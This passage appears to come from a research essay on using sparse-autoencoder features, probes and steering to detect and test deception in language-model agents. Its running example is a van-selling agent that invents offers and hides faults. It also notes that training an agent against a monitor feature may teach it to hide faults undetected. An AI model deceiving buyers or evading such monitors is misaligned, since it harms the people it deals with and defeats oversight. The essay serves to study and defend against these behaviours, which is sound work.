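> This feature predicts whether the seller is lying about its lowest price, across wordings and in new environments. Steering it at the layer, tokens and strengths tested did not measurably change the seller's moves.

A feature can be useful for a monitor even if it doesn't cause the agent's behavior. Gupta and colleagues likewise note that failed steering weakens a causal claim about a feature but doesn't refute its usefulness for detection.

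### Reading without steering

There is a real feature much like the false-limit one. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and the model often made up an answer. One SAE feature fired on 88% of these questions and on none of the questions about real things. Amplifying it up to 50 times left the refusal rate unchanged. The model could be steered, though. A direction built from the output vectors of cautious and refusing words raised refusals on a harder set of 30 questions from 13% to 60%. (The names in the first set were obviously invented, so the feature may partly respond to odd spellings.)

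Reading scores seem to predict steering poorly in general. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the activations of positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the one that controls it did not predict which behaviours could be steered.

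Timing is one possible reason. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained some probes only on final answers and others on the whole response, including the reasoning. The probes trained only on answers were significantly worse at predicting what the model would do later. The false-limit feature may likewise register a lie the seller has already decided to tell.

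Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer another reason. They distinguish input features, which track what the model reads, from output features, which change what it writes, and find that few features do both well. Their test for an output feature takes one forward pass. They amplify the feature after the words "In my experience," and look at the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. If the best-ranked of these has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$ and probability $p$, then

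$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Discarding features with a low $S_{\text{out}}$ made SAE steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark. But $S_{\text{out}}$ measures whether a feature promotes particular words, so the hidden-fault feature would probably score high. A low score for the false-limit feature would show only that it has no direct effect on the next word. The feature could still affect the seller's plan through later layers.

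A more informative next experiment is the positive control, which steers with the average difference between lying and honest turns. If this changes the seller's moves, the researchers should try steering with a group of features at the same place. If it doesn't, they should try another layer.

### Patterns of results

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the text baseline, fails the cue tests | A cue that the baseline can't see, such as position | Add that cue to the baseline |
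| Barely beats the baseline, passes the cue tests | The original episodes are full of cues, and the feature may be sound | Collect episodes with fewer cues |
| Passes the cue tests, doesn't separate matched pairs | It tracks what the message claims, whether or not the claim is true | Train a probe on the same pairs |
| Separates matched pairs, fails on held-out episodes | It is specific to one lie or environment, or the threshold doesn't transfer | Compute the AUROC for each environment |
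| Reads well, no effect when steered | Wrong tokens, a strategy spread over many features, or information the agent doesn't use | Steer with the average difference |
| Steering changes words but not moves | It promotes vocabulary | List the words its direction promotes |
| Steering changes moves, but the feature reads poorly | An output feature, or general disruption | Test ability and related directions |

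On held-out episodes, a feature can reverse its ranking rather than just lose accuracy. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1 and tested them on several kinds of lie. One probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model followed an instruction to lie about itself, but 0.13 when it denied having hazardous knowledge. The probe usually scored those denials below honest answers, so it would have flagged honest answers more often than lies. A new probe, trained on the denials and reading the activations on a follow-up question, reached 0.95, which shows that the activations contained the relevant information but the first probe had learned something else.

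Words and moves can also change separately in real models. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions that changed how models described their appetite for risk were largely separate from those that changed their choices. Even a change in choices may rely on a shortcut. After the researchers removed twelve shortcut directions, steering directions derived from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on choices, while those derived from the models' own choices kept 74%.

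The last row of the table comes from the secret-role game. When DeLeeuw and colleagues turned a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" up to its maximum, the model began to make guilty admissions that resembled public apologies. Nobody would have picked this feature from its label, and it would be an odd choice for monitoring guilt.

### Behavioural, functional and causal claims

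A sentence that describes the test, such as "adding the feature raised false declarations", is safer than one that relies on a verb such as "encodes" or "represents". Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That share is rough, because language models did much of the classification and the figure ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Their paper also uses "encodes" inconsistently. Its coding guide treats the word as a claim about mechanism, while its checklist gives it as an example of a mere association.

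Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about misaligned behaviour. Applied to the van seller, they look like this:

| Level | Example of a claim | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The seller invents an offer in 20% of episodes with an empty inbox | A measurable definition, repeated runs and checked labels |
| Functional | These inventions make buyers pay more | A consistent effect across realistic settings, usually with human buyers |
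| Causal-mechanistic | This feature contributes to the inventions | Interventions, and tests of rival explanations |

The level of evidence needed depends on the claim, and evidence at one level doesn't establish another. For example, a study can show that the feature contributes to false declarations without showing that any buyer loses money. None of the tests on the three features gives functional evidence, because the buyer in the van game follows a script. Reading tests don't give causal evidence either, even when the AUROC is high.

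The checklist for these levels begins with the researchers defining the behaviour in one to three sentences and writing down two to five other explanations. Their data should include honest examples with the same surface cues. If a language model assigns the labels, the researchers compare them with human labels and report the model's common errors. A causal claim also needs an intervention that changes the target more than it changes closely related behaviours, and a report of where the effect disappears or reverses.

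Gupta and colleagues have good evidence for the items on labels. In one experiment, the share of responses that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge model and on whether the threshold included its boundary value. They also audited DeceptionBench, a benchmark with a reported human agreement of 97.1%, and found that in 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one prompt left out the fact the model was supposed to be lying about.

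### Early warning and wrong labels

Such standards may be too slow. Waiting for a full set of controls could be a terrible decision if an agent may be about to do something irreversible, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Uuk and colleagues add that strong evidence from realistic settings may be unobtainable for the most dangerous behaviours, because responsible researchers can't stage them. A rule that requires such evidence would never trigger. They argue that weak evidence calls for sustained investment in better evaluation.

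Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting. They object to describing uncertain evidence as settled. This seems right, and simple arithmetic shows why the response matters so much. If a share $q$ of alarms is correct, acting on a correct alarm prevents a loss of $L$, and each response costs $c$, then responding pays when

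$$qL > c$$

Suppose the false-offer feature flags 58% of bad episodes and 1% of honest ones, and one episode in 1,000 is bad. About 5.5% of its alarms are then correct. Reviewing each alarm for $20 pays for itself if catching a bad episode saves more than about $360. Suspending the agent after each alarm, at a cost of $5,000, pays for itself only if stopping a bad episode saves more than about $91,000.

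A wrong label does the most harm when the feature doesn't activate. People who believe that the hidden-fault feature detects concealment will trust sellers that don't trigger it, although it misses 91% of the lies that lack the usual phrases. If the developers then train the seller to keep the feature low, the seller may learn to hide faults without calling the van "well maintained". Under the label "reassuring language about condition", the feature could still help people choose episodes to read, and they wouldn't take low activation as a sign of honesty. Correcting the label takes almost no work and doesn't delay any warnings.

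### One feature, a group or a probe

Inventing an offer involves knowing what the inbox contains, guessing what the buyer will believe and choosing to say something false. SAE training does not require one direction to represent all three. A single feature is plausible for a narrow act, such as claiming an offer that the records contradict, but much less plausible for deception in general.

Results from trained probes support the same conclusion. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained on a generic contrast between honesty and deception had an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of MASK questions, while a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. On a game in which the model is prompted to lie, the generic probe already scored 0.984, and a specialised probe did no better. Choosing the best-matching probe afterwards inflates these gains, but the advice to build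 detectors for specific threats is sensible.

Groups of features can be more sensitive than single features. Suppose nine features each separate lies from honest turns by 0.8 standard deviations, with independent noise. Averaging them triples the separation to 2.4 and raises the AUROC from about 0.71 to 0.96. But if each feature also responds to a cue by 0.3 standard deviations, the average responds to it by 0.9. Averaging increases sensitivity to the lie and to the cue by the same factor, so the cue tests are as necessary for a group as for a single feature. Grouped features did better than single ones in the Diplomacy study, but Yan and colleagues dropped features with low interest ratings before grouping, which may explain part of the difference.

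*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) shows how to test a group of features by steering. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce what one component of a layer computes. The system prompt gave Qwen3-4B a secret word to keep hidden, and the user asked for it. The researchers collected 112 features related to secrecy, keeping only those that had changed an answer when steered. They then steered the ten most frequent together and compared them with 100 random groups of ten from the rest of the list.

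Turning the ten features down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Turning them up made it withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it. Both effects were stronger than those of the random groups, a demanding control because every feature in those groups had passed the same screening. But turning the features up also made the model reveal half of the words it had been hiding, so part of the effect is probably disruption. Also, a model that keeps a secret because its instructions say so is being obedient, which is quite different from having a strategy of deception.

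Among the ten features, turning down "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" together worked in every case, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 pairs made from the other eight. Lim and colleagues report $p < 0.001$, but ranking first among 29 pairs gives a rank-test $p$ of $1/29$, or 0.034.

Steering with a group of features, rather than the false-limit feature alone, is worth trying. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features for steering only by their statistical scores works poorly. It suggests adding features that each capture part of the same concept, which researchers can find by their similarity to a probe's direction.

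The tests themselves change in a few ways:

- The researchers fix the members and their weights before testing. There are about 57 trillion ways to choose 10 features from 112, so a group chosen for its score on the test data means very little.
- If they fit the weights to labels, the group is a probe with restricted inputs, and the text baseline should get the same labels.
- Random groups of the same size, from the same pool and with the same selection, replace single random features. For steering, the combined vectors should also have the same length.
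- They remove one member at a time. In the Diplomacy study, a single feature about a tool call did most of the work of a 20-feature classifier.
- Suppressing several features at once needs a stricter check on ability. When DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed three at maximum strength, this occasionally prevented lying but badly damaged the model's coherence.

If good labels exist and the aim is only detection, a probe trained on raw activations is usually the simpler choice. Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE features detected deception about as well as raw activations did. SAE features are more useful when nobody yet knows what to look for, as with the duplicate diary entries in Diplomacy.

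### Which tests to run first

When one failure is enough to drop a feature, the cheapest order depends on what each test costs and how often it rejects a feature. If test $i$ takes $c_i$ days and rejects a share $q_i$ of the features that reach it, the expected total is lowest when the tests run in increasing order of $c_i/q_i$. With invented but reasonable figures for a feature meant as a monitor:

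| Test | Days | Share rejected | Days per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text baselines | 1 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Cue-free and cue-only texts | 3 | 50% | 6 |
| Matched pairs | 5 | 40% | 12.5 |
| Held-out episodes | 15 | 50% | 30 |

In this order, testing a feature takes 7 days on average, compared with 24 for running every test and about 18.6 for the reverse order. The calculation assumes that each test rejects the same share of features regardless of which tests came before it. In practice the failures overlap, as they do for the hidden-fault feature, so the later tests will reject a smaller share. If suitable held-out episodes already exist, the test that uses them may take a day and should run earlier.

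For a monitor, steering is the last test to run and can be skipped, because a monitor doesn't need to change the agent's behavior. For a claim that the agent uses the feature, steering should follow the matched pairs, and the held-out episodes can wait. With only one day, the best choice is to run the text baselines and then score about 50 honest turns that contain the cue words, which would have exposed the hidden-fault feature.

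A paper that gives a feature a strategic label should report at least the following:

- The model whose activations it reads, the layer, the pooling rule, the number of features searched and the method of selection.
- The claim in one to three sentences, with a result that would refute it.
- The score of the best text baseline next to the feature's score, on the same text and with the same labels.
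- Firing rates with and without the strategy, each with and without the cue.
- The average difference in matched pairs, and the differences that placebo edits produced.
- Recall on held-out episodes for each environment and type of lie, with the false-alarm rate per episode and the source of the threshold.
- For any causal claim, the effect on recorded moves at every strength tried, with the control directions and a test of general ability.
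- The tests that the researchers skipped, and the explanations that remain open.
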